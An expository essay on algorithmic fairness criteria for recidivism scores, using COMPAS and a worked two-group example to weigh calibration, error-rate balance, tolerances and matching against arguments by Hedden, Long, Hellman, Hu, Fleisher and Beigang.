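A designer can also replace calibration within groups with a weaker condition. One such condition, Spanning, requires only that each group's base rate lie between the lowest and highest scores in that group. It rules out scoring everyone at 43.5%, since neither group has that base rate, but it is compatible with balance. For example, if the court gives a score of 70% to everyone the equal-error lottery labels high-risk and 20% to everyone else, balance holds almost exactly and both base rates fall between the two scores.

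However, a judge could not read those scores as probabilities of reoffending. In group B, 37% of people scored at 20% would reoffend, and in group A only 56% of those scored at 70% would. Spanning is also easy to satisfy, since each group needs only one person with a score of 0 and one with a score of 1, whatever everyone else gets. Its defenders propose it as a minimum requirement, to be combined with others.

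Weakening a criterion does not always remove the conflict. Suppose a court required only that the average score exceed the base rate by the same amount in each group. If balance holds, the gap between the groups' average scores equals the base-rate gap multiplied by y − x. The court's condition requires these two gaps to be equal, so y − x must be 1, which again means perfect prediction.

Another approach keeps the original criteria but lets the groups differ slightly on each. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of false-positive rates, false-negative rates and PPVs that satisfy Chouldechova's identity in two groups while differing between them by no more than a set tolerance. Across all pairs of base rates, the number rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a tolerance of five points, there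 were many combinations when base rates differed by less than 20 points, as they do in Broward County and in the example.

Bell and colleagues call these combinations of rates feasible models, but the available information may be too poor to achieve them. Their tests on real data have a similar limitation. For 16 prediction tasks on subjects such as exam results, loans and diabetes, a program that knew everyone's outcome searched for a list of people that met the criteria. It often found one, but a score that has to predict the outcomes might not. In a census task on travel times, where rates differed by up to 21 points between races, lists covering 5% to 55% of people worked. For a Ukrainian exam in German, where the rural and urban rates differed by 18 points, no list did.

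In the example, the available information is enough to meet a five-point tolerance. The court labels 240 people in group A high risk, including 40 drawn by lot from those with one or two priors. In group B, it labels 290 of the 500 people with three or more priors high risk. The table compares these labels with the earlier ones.

| Rule | False-positive rate (A / B) | False-negative rate (A / B) | High-risk people who reoffend (A / B) | Low-risk people who reoffend (A / B) |
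|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three priors for everyone | 9.4% / 30.6% | 61.1% / 31.4% | 70% / 70% | 27.5% / 32.0% |
| Lottery to equalize false-positive rates | 9.4% / 9.4% | 61.1% / 79.0% | 70% / 70% | 27.5% / 47.6% |
| Lotteries to equalize both error rates | 26.3% / 26.3% | 41.1% / 41.0% | 55.8% / 70% | 23.9% / 36.7% |
| Lotteries to come within five points | 13.1% / 17.8% | 56.7% / 60.2% | 65% / 70% | 26.8% / 43.2% |

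The tolerance applies only to the first three columns of figures. In the last column, the low-risk label is further from parity than under the original cutoff. The scheme also still depends on group membership. A rule that ignores group could meet the same tolerance by randomly labeling one in six people with three or more priors high risk, but it would miss 94% of group A's reoffenders and 89% of group B's. Bell and colleagues find that criteria are easier to satisfy together when few people are selected. This case suggests one reason, which is that the two groups automatically have almost the same error rates when a court labels hardly anyone high risk.

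A five-point tolerance would also reduce the tradeoff for COMPAS. If white defendants' labels stayed the same, the identity would allow a false-negative rate of about 52% for Black defendants, compared with about 70% under exact parity. Even 52% is nearly double the actual rate of 28%.

Hsu, Mazumder and colleagues, in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, automate this kind of compromise. They sort scores into bins and compute the probability of moving a person from one bin to another for each group. The program moves people as little as possible while keeping violations of several criteria, including equalized odds and predictive parity, within chosen limits. In one test on new data, the largest violation of equalized odds fell from 0.033 to 0.014, and the AUC hardly changed. The largest gap in reoffending rates between groups in the same bin stayed at 15 points. The limits apply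 to each bin separately, so small differences in the same direction can add up to a sizable gap in average scores.

Two further possibilities change the problem itself. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* proves that error-rate balance and predictive parity can hold together when people adjust their behavior to the decision rule. The identity still applies, so with imperfect labels this can happen only if the rule makes the groups' base rates equal. The proof shows what is possible in a model, and a court would need evidence that defendants respond this way. Elzayn and Goldin show that the impossibility need not hold for outcomes that are not yes-or-no, such as a number of arrests, although similar conflicts return under some conditions. But recidivism scores almost always predict a yes-or-no outcome.

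### Which criteria can hold together

*Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions* (Defrance and De Bie, 2025) examines which of seven common fairness criteria yes-or-no labels can satisfy together. It counts a combination as possible if labels can satisfy it exactly over a range of unequal base rates without forcing any of the four counts (true and false positives, true and false negatives) to a fixed value. All pairs are possible, but only five of the 35 sets of three are, and no set of four is. Once the base rates are given, only four quantities can still vary in the labels of two groups, and each additional criterion usually reduces that number by one.

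On this map, predictive parity is compatible with equal false-positive rates or equal false-negative rates, but not both. Combining it with equal false-negative rates also satisfies a third criterion, an equal ratio of false negatives to false positives. In the example's second lottery, that ratio is 3.7 in each group. Error-rate balance can instead be combined with equal overall accuracy. It can also be combined with labeling the same share of each group high risk, but only if the labels are unrelated to who reoffends and therefore no better than a coin toss.

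Defrance and De Bie apply the map to COMPAS with base rates of 43% and 54%. They consider equal false-positive rates and predictive parity the most relevant criteria, because a false positive is the worst error for a defendant, but combining the two produces a large difference in accuracy between the races. Error-rate balance allows a wide range of labels with smaller differences. They still think the choice among criteria is an ethical question that accuracy should not decide, though a severe loss of accuracy may rule out some combinations.

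## Are unequal error rates unfair when records explain them?

In the two-group example, every redesign that closes the gap in error rates either discards information or treats people with the same record differently. A court that keeps the score must therefore ask whether the gap wrongs anyone. If the high-risk label carries a 12-month penalty, Chouldechova's result implies that group B's non-reoffenders serve about 2.5 months more on average than group A's. With the same penalty attached to the COMPAS labels in Broward County, Black defendants who were not rearrested would have served about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who were not.

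But each non-reoffender serves either a full extra year or no extra time, not the group average. In group B, 150 serve the extra year and 340 do not. In group A, 60 do and 580 do not. All 210 people who serve the extra year have three or more priors, and each would have received the same year with the same record in the other group. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether the higher average is an injury to group B or only the sum of many decisions that were each fair.

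### A fair predictor that fails ten tests

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, looks for a clearly fair predictor and checks which fairness criteria it fails, since fairness cannot require a criterion that a fair predictor fails. In the example, people randomly receive coins with different biases, each labeled with its exact chance of landing heads. They are then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The predictor uses the number on the label as its score, predicts heads if the number is above 50%, and ignores the rooms.

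Room A has 12 people with 75% coins and 8 people with 12.5% coins. Room B has 10 people with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. If the coins land exactly in line with their labels, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads. The base rates are equal, so the impossibility theorems do not apply, but the rooms still differ on almost everything:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
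| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| People predicted heads who get heads | 75% | 60% |
| People predicted tails who get tails | 87.5% | 60% |
| Predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |

Hedden collects eleven criteria from the literature, and this predictor violates all except calibration within groups. The cause is again infra-marginality, since room A holds the clear cases and room B holds coins close to 50%. The predictor violates predictive parity as well as error-rate balance, which is awkward for Northpointe's side too. For instance, *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026) treats equal predictive values across groups as the single formal test of a non-discriminatory procedure, and the coin predictor would fail it.

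Hedden admits that defendants are not coins, but a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a criterion is necessary for fairness. Some critics object that the coin case is not comparable, because a recidivism score infers one person's risk from other people's behavior and the coin labels do not. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, addresses this objection by supposing that the coins come from factory runs and that each label records how earlier coins from the same run landed. Hedden also offers a version in which people with calibrated recidivism scores are randomly assigned to two rooms. The error rates may differ between the rooms, but however unjust the people's records are, the score does not treat anyone unfairly because of their room.

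In all of these versions, the room has no influence on the coin or the record. This matters because, on Hedden's definition, a predictor is unfair to people in virtue of their group only if group membership causes or explains how it treats them. In a footnote, Hedden concedes that this includes indirect causes, where membership causes some other trait and the trait causes the treatment, even if the decision-maker knows nothing about the group. If belonging to group B is part of why someone has three priors, then a penalty for three priors might be unfair to that person in virtue of their group. Hedden also mentions a narrower definition that requires the decision-maker to know the person's group and act on it, and the court would not be unfair on that definition. The predictor in the coin example is not unfair on either definition, so Hedden does not need to choose between them, but anyone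 who applies the argument to criminal records does.

### Who would rather be in the other group?

Long reaches a similar conclusion by asking what a wrongly labeled person could complain about. In Long's example, a teacher grades papers from two class sections. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, 2 of them by mistake, and 20 Bs in section 2, 4 of them by mistake, so a B is correct 80% of the time in both sections. But the false-positive rate, meaning the share of A papers that got a B, is 2 out of 20 (10%) in section 1 and 4 out of 10 (40%) in section 2.

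Filbert, a student in section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that his section made him four times as likely to suffer this mistake. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, where the teacher would have graded his paper in the same way and a B would have had the same 20% chance of being wrong. Long then supposes that the teacher grades section 1 more harshly and gives 12 Bs, 3 of them by mistake. The false-positive rate there is now 15%, still far below section 2's 40%, but Filbert should prefer section 2 because its Bs are more reliable. Long concludes that a higher false-positive rate is not enough to show unfairness if it gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group, because then nobody has a complaint based on it.

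The grading example is flawed because Bs are equally reliable in the two sections but As are not. By Long's numbers, 18 of the 20 As in section 1 are correct, compared with 6 of the 10 in section 2, which is Filbert's. The argument doesn't need this example, however. In the two-group example every score is calibrated, and a non-reoffender in group B with three priors would still get the same label in group A.

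More seriously, Long's first premise is secure only if group membership does not affect a defendant's record. Filbert's paper would be the same in either section. If a defendant's record would also be the same in either group, Long is right that the defendant would gain nothing by switching, and a comparison limited to people with equal records would confirm it. But suppose someone knows that they will never reoffend and does not know what their record will be. They face a 30.6% chance of the high-risk label in group B and 9.4% in group A, so they have good reason to prefer group A.

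### Fair cutoffs and unequal harms

According to Long, a procedure's fairness depends on its cutoffs. A court that labels people must weigh the harm of a false positive against the harm of a false negative. If it minimizes expected harm, the right cutoff is the harm of a false positive divided by the sum of the two harms. A court that considers them equally bad should label everyone whose risk is above 50%. If a needless extra year is twice as bad as a missed reoffender, the cutoff is 67%. In the example, nobody's risk lies between 40% and 70%, so the three-prior cutoff suits any court that considers a false positive at least two thirds as bad as a false negative and at most two and a third times as bad.

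On this view, the court treats two groups fairly if it gives their members' interests the same weight. Miscalibration breaks this rule. Long imagines that a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and 60% for Black defendants, and that judges who do not know this detain everyone with an 8. Black defendants with that score are then twice as likely to be detained needlessly, as if the judges had openly set a lower cutoff for them. Unequal false-positive rates can arise even when the court applies the same standard to both groups.

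Long does accept separate cutoffs when the harms differ. Suppose an extra year in prison does more damage in group B because more families there depend on a single earner, so that a false positive is three times as bad as a false negative. The cutoff for group B is then 75%, and the court labels nobody in the group high risk. This reason would apply even if the base rates were equal. Long thinks pretrial detention is probably worse for Black defendants and their communities, and allows that each needless detention may do more harm in a community that already has many of them. A high false-positive rate would then justify a higher cutoff because of the harm it does. In criminal justice, this concession gives ProPublica's side much of what it wants, but a court would need evidence about the harms, which error rates do not provide.

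The error-rate standard is hardest to defend when the label helps people. Long imagines a program that gives cash to defendants with a high risk of rearrest. Equal false-positive rates would then require a higher cutoff for Black defendants, and fewer of them would get the money. Similarly, if the high-risk label in the two-group example brought a place in a job program, the lottery that lowers group B's false-positive rate to 9.4% would take places away from 347 of its members. One could reasonably answer that the standard was meant only for labels that burden people, as in ProPublica's case, but the complaint would then be about the burden and who bears it.

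### Innocent people who look risky

Error-rate balance rests on the intuition that people who will not reoffend should all run the same risk of being treated as future reoffenders. Long thinks this intuition comes from a different kind of case. Suppose 150 people, 50 men and 100 women, are all known to be short enough for a caving trip, but 30 of them must stay home. A fair organizer would hold a lottery that gives each man and woman the same one-in-five chance of exclusion. A court cannot hold such a lottery among non-reoffenders because it does not know who they are.

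Defenders of the standard reply that fairness can depend on facts the decision-maker cannot see. If innocent people from one town were convicted more often than innocent people from another, they would have a grievance even if every jury had weighed its evidence properly and the fault lay in the evidence itself. Poverty and exclusion tend to produce signs of risk, such as unemployment or an unstable address, among people who will never commit another crime as well as among those who will. Some philosophers call this evidentiary unfairness.

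In the two-group example, only defendants with a clean record can get the lowest score. Group B's non-reoffenders are just as harmless as group A's, but the share of them with a clean record is about half as large.

This defense has to account for Hedden's coin example, where error rates are unequal but nobody is wronged. One answer is to count errors by comparing predictions with what a person is disposed to do, rather than with what actually happens. A 60% coin favors heads, so predicting heads is correct about the coin even if it lands tails. Counted this way, the predictor makes no mistakes in either room, so error-rate balance holds and the example is not a counterexample to the revised standard.

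This standard's result for the two-group example depends on what the 70% figure means. If each person with three priors has a real 70% chance of reoffending, then all of them are truly high-risk and the false-positive rate is zero in both groups. If instead 70% of them were always going to reoffend and the other 30% never would, the rates are 9.4% and 30.6% as before. Both possibilities produce identical rearrest data, so an audit like ProPublica's could not show which is true. This is a serious weakness in a standard that is supposed to guide courts.

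The truth for real defendants is probably somewhere in between. A 45-year-old man with three old convictions and a 19-year-old man with three recent ones have the same count but very different chances of reoffending. If a court could easily learn such facts and does not, defendants who do not reoffend have a solid complaint, and group B has more such defendants with three priors. A similar standard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Lazar and Stone, calls a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and could be improved for that group without an unreasonable burden on others. In the two-group example, the labels are wrong for 28% of group A and 31% of group B, so accuracy is only three percentage points lower for group B.

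### The balance between two kinds of error

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that Northpointe's measure bears on what a judge should believe about a person with a given score, while ProPublica's bears on what the judge should do, and that fairness usually concerns actions. Long's example of the miscalibrated 8 is a good reply, because a judge who acts on a false belief about one group's risk also treats that group worse.

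Hellman prefers to compare groups by their ratio of false positives to false negatives, and does not claim that equal error rates are required. She regards a difference in this ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness, but not as unfair in itself. A tool that makes many false positives for each false negative errs on the side of caution at the expense of the people it labels high-risk, and it seems wrong to do this for one group and the opposite for another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Babic and Johnson King use the same ratio to judge whether a decision-maker cares equally about both groups.

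In the two-group example, the court makes 60 false positives and 220 false negatives in group A, a ratio of about one to four. In group B it makes 150 false positives and 160 false negatives, or nearly one to one. For COMPAS, the ratio was about three to two for Black defendants and three to four for white defendants.

Hellman sometimes refers to the ratio of the two numbers and sometimes to the ratio of the two rates, which Hedden treats as separate criteria. The choice affects the size of the gap between groups. In the example, group B's ratio is 3.4 times group A's by numbers and 6.4 times by rates. For COMPAS, the Black ratio is 2.0 times the white ratio by numbers and 3.3 times by rates.

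The court in the example applies one cutoff to everyone, so it makes the same trade-off between the two errors for every defendant. Group B has more people above the cutoff, where the only possible error is a false positive, and fewer below it, where the only possible error is a false negative. On either version, this makes the court look as if it cares less about wrongly punishing members of group B, but a difference in the ratio cannot show that it cares unequally.

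Hellman's claim is more modest than that and more defensible. She thinks an unequal ratio suggests that the data may be biased or that the tool may be compounding an earlier injustice. The records in the example are accurate by assumption, which rules out biased data. But the example gives no reason for group B's longer records, so the tool may still be compounding an earlier injustice. An unequal ratio is a reason to find out why the records differ, but the ratio will differ in this way almost anywhere that one group has much longer records, so it cannot show whether the history behind them was just.

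Hellman's main remedy is a more accurate tool, and she would let designers use race to decide which traits should count for which defendants. Unstable housing, for example, may predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black defendants. She argues that American constitutional law permits more of this than designers assume. Greater accuracy would spare people harm, but it might not change the ratio of false positives to false negatives. If the court knew the true outcome for a random half of the defendants, false positives in group B would fall from 150 to 75 and false negatives from 160 to 80, leaving the ratio the same. Hellman's warning sign can therefore remain after much of the harm is gone.

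### What a calibrated score says about one person

Hedden and Long both keep calibration because, without it, a score of 8 could correspond to different risks in different groups, and a judge would have to know a defendant's group to interpret it. So people usually say that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for everyone. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that this is a mistake, because each person belongs to many groups and calibration in one is little evidence of calibration in the others.

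Hu imagines a tool that gives a score of 8 to Jamal, a Black man of 35, and Emily, a white woman of 20. The tool is calibrated for every combination of race and age, so the outcome occurs for 80% of the people with an 8 in each combination. But it occurs for 92.5% of men with an 8 and 67.5% of women. The two 8s therefore mean the same thing if we classify Jamal and Emily by race, but not if we classify them by sex. If the policy is to deny some opportunity to anyone with a risk of at least 80%, Emily loses it, although the rate for women with her score is well below that.

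Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. A person's chance of reoffending seems to depend on which group we place them in, and there is no agreed rule for choosing the group. A designer can't solve this by calibrating the score for every group, because only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for all of them. The people any other predictor got wrong would themselves form a group for which its score was miscalibrated. Hu's problem arises in practice with COMPAS, whose scores are roughly calibrated by race but not by sex.

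Hu considers the reply that calibration was only ever meant to apply to groups. She thinks a person gains little from learning that members of one of their groups are scored accurately on average. She also rejects Hedden's idea that miscalibration by race treats people differently because of their race. She argues that a tool combining many inputs does not begin by classifying someone as a Black person or a woman, so a person's group is not necessarily the reason their score is wrong. She allows exceptions, such as a group too small for the tool to have learned its patterns.

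The best defense of calibration makes a limited claim. Hedden says only that it is the one statistical criterion his argument does not rule out and that it may be necessary for fairness, not that it is sufficient. If a score is miscalibrated by race, race carries information that the score has missed, and a judge who learns this has a reason to read the score differently for Black and white defendants. Hu's argument does not undermine that reason, but it does undermine the stronger claim that a judge with a calibrated score can be sure of treating individuals alike.

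Even the weaker requirement, calibration, can conflict with the popular rule against using group membership. Hedden describes a case where the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a 10% coin and everyone in room B has a 30% coin. The only calibrated score is one based on the room. If forced to choose, Hedden would give up the rule against using group membership. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* instead gives up calibration. It argues that people do not think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring decisions unfairly biased, and that algorithms should not face a stricter rule.

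Hu's objection applies to error rates as well. Group B's false-positive rate is 30.6%, but none of its non-reoffenders faces that risk in court, since those with three or more priors are certain to get the label and those with fewer are certain not to. Her criticism also applies to the simplified examples that most of this debate relies on. In Hedden's example a person has only a room and a coin, in Long's only a section and a paper, and in the two-group example only a group and a record, so the question of which other groups matter never comes up. Suppose that in both groups, half of the people with three or more priors are under 25 and have an 85% chance of reoffending, while the older half have a 55% chance. The score of 70% is still calibrated in groups A and B, but nobody who receives it has a 70% chance of reoffending.

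### Fairness criteria as evidence

Fleisher thinks the search for a criterion that fairness requires is misguided, and that calibration has counterexamples too. Suppose a city is deciding which houses need lead paint removed. Missing a contaminated house could poison a child, and treatment is cheap, so its system gives every house the top score of 10. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so a 10 means a higher risk for their houses than for white homeowners' houses, and calibration fails even though no homeowner has been treated unfairly. Calibration can also hold in a system designed to discriminate. A lender that scores applicants by zip code in order to exclude Black neighborhoods may find that Black and white applicants within each zip code default equally often.

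The lead case is weaker than the lending case because a score of 10 for every house is really a decision to treat every house, and Hedden separates the fairness of decisions from the fairness of predictions. But the lending case doesn't contradict Hedden's position, because Hedden accepts that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness.

Fleisher proposes treating every criterion as evidence of fairness or unfairness that further facts can cancel or outweigh, much as fingerprints on a weapon are evidence of guilt although an innocent person may have touched it. For COMPAS, calibration by race counts in the tool's favor and the gap in false-positive rates counts against it. Fleisher gives the gap more weight because people wrongly labeled high-risk may go to jail needlessly.

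On the evidence account, the strength of a piece of evidence depends on how likely we would be to see it if the hypothesis were true. In the two-group example, a perfectly even-handed score is certain to produce the gap, so the gap gives us no reason to doubt the score. Fleisher says much the same about a credit score that consumers use to judge their own finances, where we should expect unequal false-positive rates if repayment rates differ. Fleisher reaches a different verdict on COMPAS because the question there is about the whole criminal justice system. The argument is that in a just society, Black and white defendants would have similar rearrest rates and a fair score could satisfy both sides, so the gap is evidence that something has gone wrong, perhaps in policing or in economic opportunity.

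Fleisher also warns against fixes that remove the evidence of a problem without solving it. In the example, a court could equalize the false-positive rates by labeling more people in group A high risk. It would have to randomly choose about 227 more people from those with one or two priors, 136 of whom would never reoffend, and this would not help anyone in group B.

Hedden and Fleisher agree that the causes may lie outside the score. Hedden infers that the best response may be to leave the predictor alone and change something else, such as the tax code, criminal justice policy or the cutoff that judges apply. Fleisher argues that no one can judge a score apart from the institutions that use it, and that a score which passes on the effects of past injustice compounds them. On Hedden's view, an accurate tool is not at fault even if the records it uses are the product of injustice, whereas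 on Fleisher's, a court that adopts the tool bears some blame.

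## What changes when only people with the same record are compared?

Long's argument holds for a defendant whose record would be the same in either group, and it suggests another way to look for bias. An auditor can compare group A's non-reoffenders only with group B's non-reoffenders who have the same number of priors, instead of comparing all of them. In the two-group example, every gap between the groups then disappears.

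### Balance within a record

Conditional balance requires that, among people who share some feature, such as the prior-offense count, non-reoffenders have the same average score in each group. The average score for reoffenders must also be the same in each group. For yes-or-no labels, this means equal false-positive and false-negative rates. Chouldechova points out that an auditor can restrict any of the criteria in this way, and that the identity connecting error rates to base rates still holds within each subgroup.

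In the example, group A has 60 non-reoffenders with three or more priors and group B has 150. Everyone with that record scores 0.70, so the average score is the same for both sets of non-reoffenders. They all get the high-risk label, so the false-positive rate in that band is 100% for both groups. In the other two bands it is zero for both. If the label adds 12 months, non-reoffenders with the same record serve the same extra time in either group. The average penalty for non-reoffenders differs by 2.5 months between the groups only because a larger share of group B's non-reoffenders have three or more priors.

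The conflict disappears within a band because the base rates there are equal, which is one of the two exceptions to Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem. The example's score gives everyone in a band that band's base rate, so everyone with three or more priors gets 70%. The score therefore distinguishes only between people in different bands, and conditional balance never compares them.

This depends on priors being the only input. Suppose the score also uses age, and that among people with three or more priors, those under 25 have an 85% chance of reoffending and older people have a 55% chance. Suppose 40% of group A's members in this band are under 25, compared with 60% of group B's, and the court labels only the younger people high risk. The label is right 85% of the time in both groups, but the base rates within the band are 67% for group A and 73% for group B, and the false-positive rates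 are 18% and 33%. An auditor who held only priors fixed would find the same conflict as before on a smaller scale, but the gap would disappear if the auditor also held age fixed. As Chouldechova says, somebody has to decide how closely matched the people being compared should be.

### Holding every input fixed

The finest possible comparison is within a cell, a set of people with identical inputs. Everyone in a cell gets the same score, unless the score uses group membership. Reoffenders and non-reoffenders from both groups therefore have the same average score, so conditional balance holds whatever the score is and whoever reoffends.

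Even a foolish score would therefore pass. If the court labeled people with no priors high risk and everyone else low risk, the false-positive rate would be 100% for both groups among people with no priors and zero for both groups in every other band. Fleisher's lender, who scores applicants by zip code in order to exclude Black neighborhoods, would pass a comparison within zip codes. *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (2017) explains that holding an attribute fixed allows the decision rule to discriminate on it. If every input is held fixed, the only remaining requirement is that the score not use group membership. COMPAS has no input for race, so it would pass without any check of outcomes.

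Predictive parity also changes meaning within a cell. If everyone in a cell is labeled high-risk, the share of them who reoffend is the cell's base rate, so parity holds if people with that record reoffend at the same rate in both groups. This can fail, as it does for men and women in Broward County. A designer cannot fix it by reweighting the same inputs, because reoffense rates depend on the defendants and how often police arrest them. Under full conditioning, then, every group-blind score meets ProPublica's criterion, while Northpointe's depends on whether the record predicts equally well for both groups.

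The comparison also needs members of both groups in each cell. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) defines a related condition, equal treatment of the groups at each level of some feature, only for levels that occur in both groups. Twenty yes-or-no questions have more than a million possible combinations of answers, so few defendants in a county would share a cell. Hedden's coin example is an extreme case because no coin label occurs in both rooms, so there is nobody to compare.

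Auditors merge prior-offense counts into bands such as "three or more", but people in the same band can have different records. Group A's members in that band might mostly have three or four priors, while group B's mostly have ten.

The choice of what to hold fixed therefore matters more than the arithmetic that follows. In *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) propose that no inequality between groups should remain among people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes. They leave that justification to a separate theory of justice, which might base it on need, responsibility or desert. They show that ProPublica's and Northpointe's criteria correspond to incompatible views of what justifies unequal outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that the maxim of treating like cases alike supports either side,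 depending on which likeness matters. An auditor who holds the record fixed has decided that people with the same number of priors are alike in the way that matters.

### Matching the two groups

Checking each cell separately produces many small comparisons. Matching combines them into one by building two groups whose members have the same recorded features. Statisticians developed it for observational studies, in which researchers cannot assign treatment at random. Researchers instead compare treated people with similar untreated people, so that differences in age or health are not mistaken for effects of the treatment. In a fairness audit, the two groups differ by race instead of treatment.

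*Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility* (Honenberger, Ola and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to match people before comparing them. An auditor can pair people with identical features, or pair each person with the nearest available match. The auditor can also sort people into subgroups by sex, age band and prior-offense band, then equalize the numbers of the two races in each subgroup by randomly deleting people from the larger group or duplicating randomly chosen people in the smaller one. Afterwards the auditor checks whether the matched groups are similar, though there is no standard threshold for how similar they must be.

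In the two-group example, deletion means keeping the smaller number in each band. That leaves 200 people with no priors, 300 with one or two, and 200 with three or more from each group:

| Prior offenses | Score | Matched group A: reoffend / do not | Matched group B: reoffend / do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 40 / 160 | 40 / 160 |
| One or two | 40% | 120 / 180 | 120 / 180 |
| Three or more | 70% | 140 / 60 | 140 / 60 |
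| All | | 300 / 400 | 300 / 400 |

With the cutoff at three priors, both groups now have a false-positive rate of 15% (60 of 400) and a false-negative rate of 53.3% (160 of 300), and 70% of the people labeled high risk in each group reoffend. The underlying scores are also calibrated and balanced, averaging 0.365 for non-reoffenders and 0.513 for reoffenders in each group.

Equal base rates alone would not have produced this result. Hedden's rooms have equal base rates, but the predictor there still fails ten criteria. Matching also gives the two groups the same mix of low, medium and high risks, whereas the mix differs between the rooms.

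### Beigang's reconciliation

Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, uses matching to reconcile the two sides of the dispute. One of Beigang's examples shows why error rates alone are a poor guide. In the courtroom version in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2024), a trial system treats youth as evidence of guilt in violent crimes, because young people commit more of them. Christians tend to be younger than Muslims in one county and older in another, so the same rules convict innocent Christians more often in the first and innocent Muslims more often in the second. Judged by error rates, the system is biased against both religions, which makes little sense.

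Di Bello and colleagues say that religion and age are merely correlated in the example, so a defendant with a different religion would still be the same age and get the same verdict. Loi and colleagues reject a similar example of Beigang's, in which an algorithm is biased against the young and one ethnic group has more young members. They think the algorithm is unfair to that group even though the cause is an age bias. Loi is an author of both papers. The objection is strongest if the penalty on youth is itself unjustified, since the group with more young people then suffers more of the injustice. If age is a fair thing to consider, it is less clear what the group could object to.

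Beigang's doctoral thesis, *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, describes the solution as using matching to modify both equalized odds and predictive parity so that they no longer conflict. The argument runs as follows:

1. Error rates and predictive values both depend on how the score treats each record and on how common each record is in a group. Only the treatment can be unfair on the part of the score.
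2. Matching gives the two groups the same number of people with each record, so that any remaining difference cannot come from how common the records are.
3. If people with the same record have the same chance of reoffending in both groups, the matched groups have the same base rate, and the impossibility theorem no longer applies.
4. A score that ignores group membership then produces the same numbers of true and false positives and negatives in each matched group, so it satisfies both criteria.
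5. If the score treats the groups differently, the matched groups will show it, because they do not differ in any other way.

Matched groups do settle some cases that the raw figures could not. The table applies five rules to the 700 people in each matched group:

| Rule | False-positive rate (A / B) | False-negative rate (A / B) | High-risk people who reoffend (A / B) | Low-risk people who reoffend (A / B) |
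|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three priors for everyone | 15% / 15% | 53.3% / 53.3% | 70% / 70% | 32% / 32% |
| One prior for everyone | 60% / 60% | 13.3% / 13.3% | 52% / 52% | 20% / 20% |
| Three priors in A, one prior in B | 15% / 60% | 53.3% / 13.3% | 70% / 52% | 32% / 20% |
| Three priors in A, half of such people in B by lot | 15% / 7.5% | 53.3% / 76.7% | 70% / 70% | 32% / 38.3% |
| Only people with no priors | 40% / 40% | 86.7% / 86.7% | 20% / 20% | 52% / 52% |

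An auditor using predictive parity could have accused the court with the one-prior cutoff of bias against group A before matching, but not after. The court that holds group B to a harsher standard now fails both criteria, so ProPublica and Northpointe would agree about it.

The lottery in the fourth row is a problem for a stronger claim. Honenberger and colleagues read Beigang as holding that, with perfectly matched groups, a truly unfair system would fail both criteria to the same extent. The lottery treats members of the two groups differently, yet its high-risk label is right 70% of the time in both. The difference shows up only in the error rates and in how often the low-risk label is right. A weaker claim is true. If the base rates are equal, each label is as reliable in one group as in the other, and the labels carry some information, then the error rates must be equal too. Predictive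 parity therefore has to cover both labels, as Benger and Ligett define it, to agree with error-rate balance about which systems pass. Even then, a system that fails both criteria can fail them by different amounts.

The last row shows that the reconciliation has the same weakness as full conditioning, since a court passes every test even if the only people it labels high risk are those with clean records.

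In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) raise a different objection. They argue that Beigang misstates Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem as a conflict between two conditions. The first is that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in each group. The second is that each score is equally common among the reoffenders of each group, and likewise among the non-reoffenders. The theorem actually concerns calibration and average scores, and Nielsen and Stewart give a case where the two conditions hold together, with every reoffender scored at 80% and every non-reoffender at 75%. Their correction is right but of little use to courts. When base rates differ, the two conditions can hold together only if reoffenders and non-reoffenders never receive the same score, which means the score must still separate them perfectly. The correction does not undermine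 Beigang's argument about matching.

An auditor can match people on the features in the file, but people with identical files may still differ in ways that affect reoffending. Suppose people with three or more priors had a 60% chance of reoffending in group A and 70% in group B. In the matched groups, the false-positive rates would be 19% and 15%, and the shares of high-risk people who reoffend would be 60% and 70%. Both criteria would fail even though the court had applied one rule to everyone. The problem would be that the same record goes with different reoffending rates in the two groups, which matching on that record could not fix.

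*Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (2022) gives a parallel result. It defines causal versions of the two criteria, based on the effects of group membership, and proves that some classifier can satisfy both if membership has no average effect on the outcome. In both approaches, the conflict disappears only when the groups do not differ in the outcome, either because the auditor selected them that way or because membership does not affect it.

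### The people left out of the match

Matching removed 300 people from each group. Those from group A all had clean records and low-risk labels, and 240 of them did not reoffend. Without them, the group's false-positive rate rises from 9.4% to 15%. Those from group B all had three or more priors and high-risk labels, and they include 90 of the group's 150 false positives. Without them, the rate falls from 30.6% to 15%. Matching does not change anyone's label, so if a high-risk label adds a year to a sentence, those 90 people still serve it.

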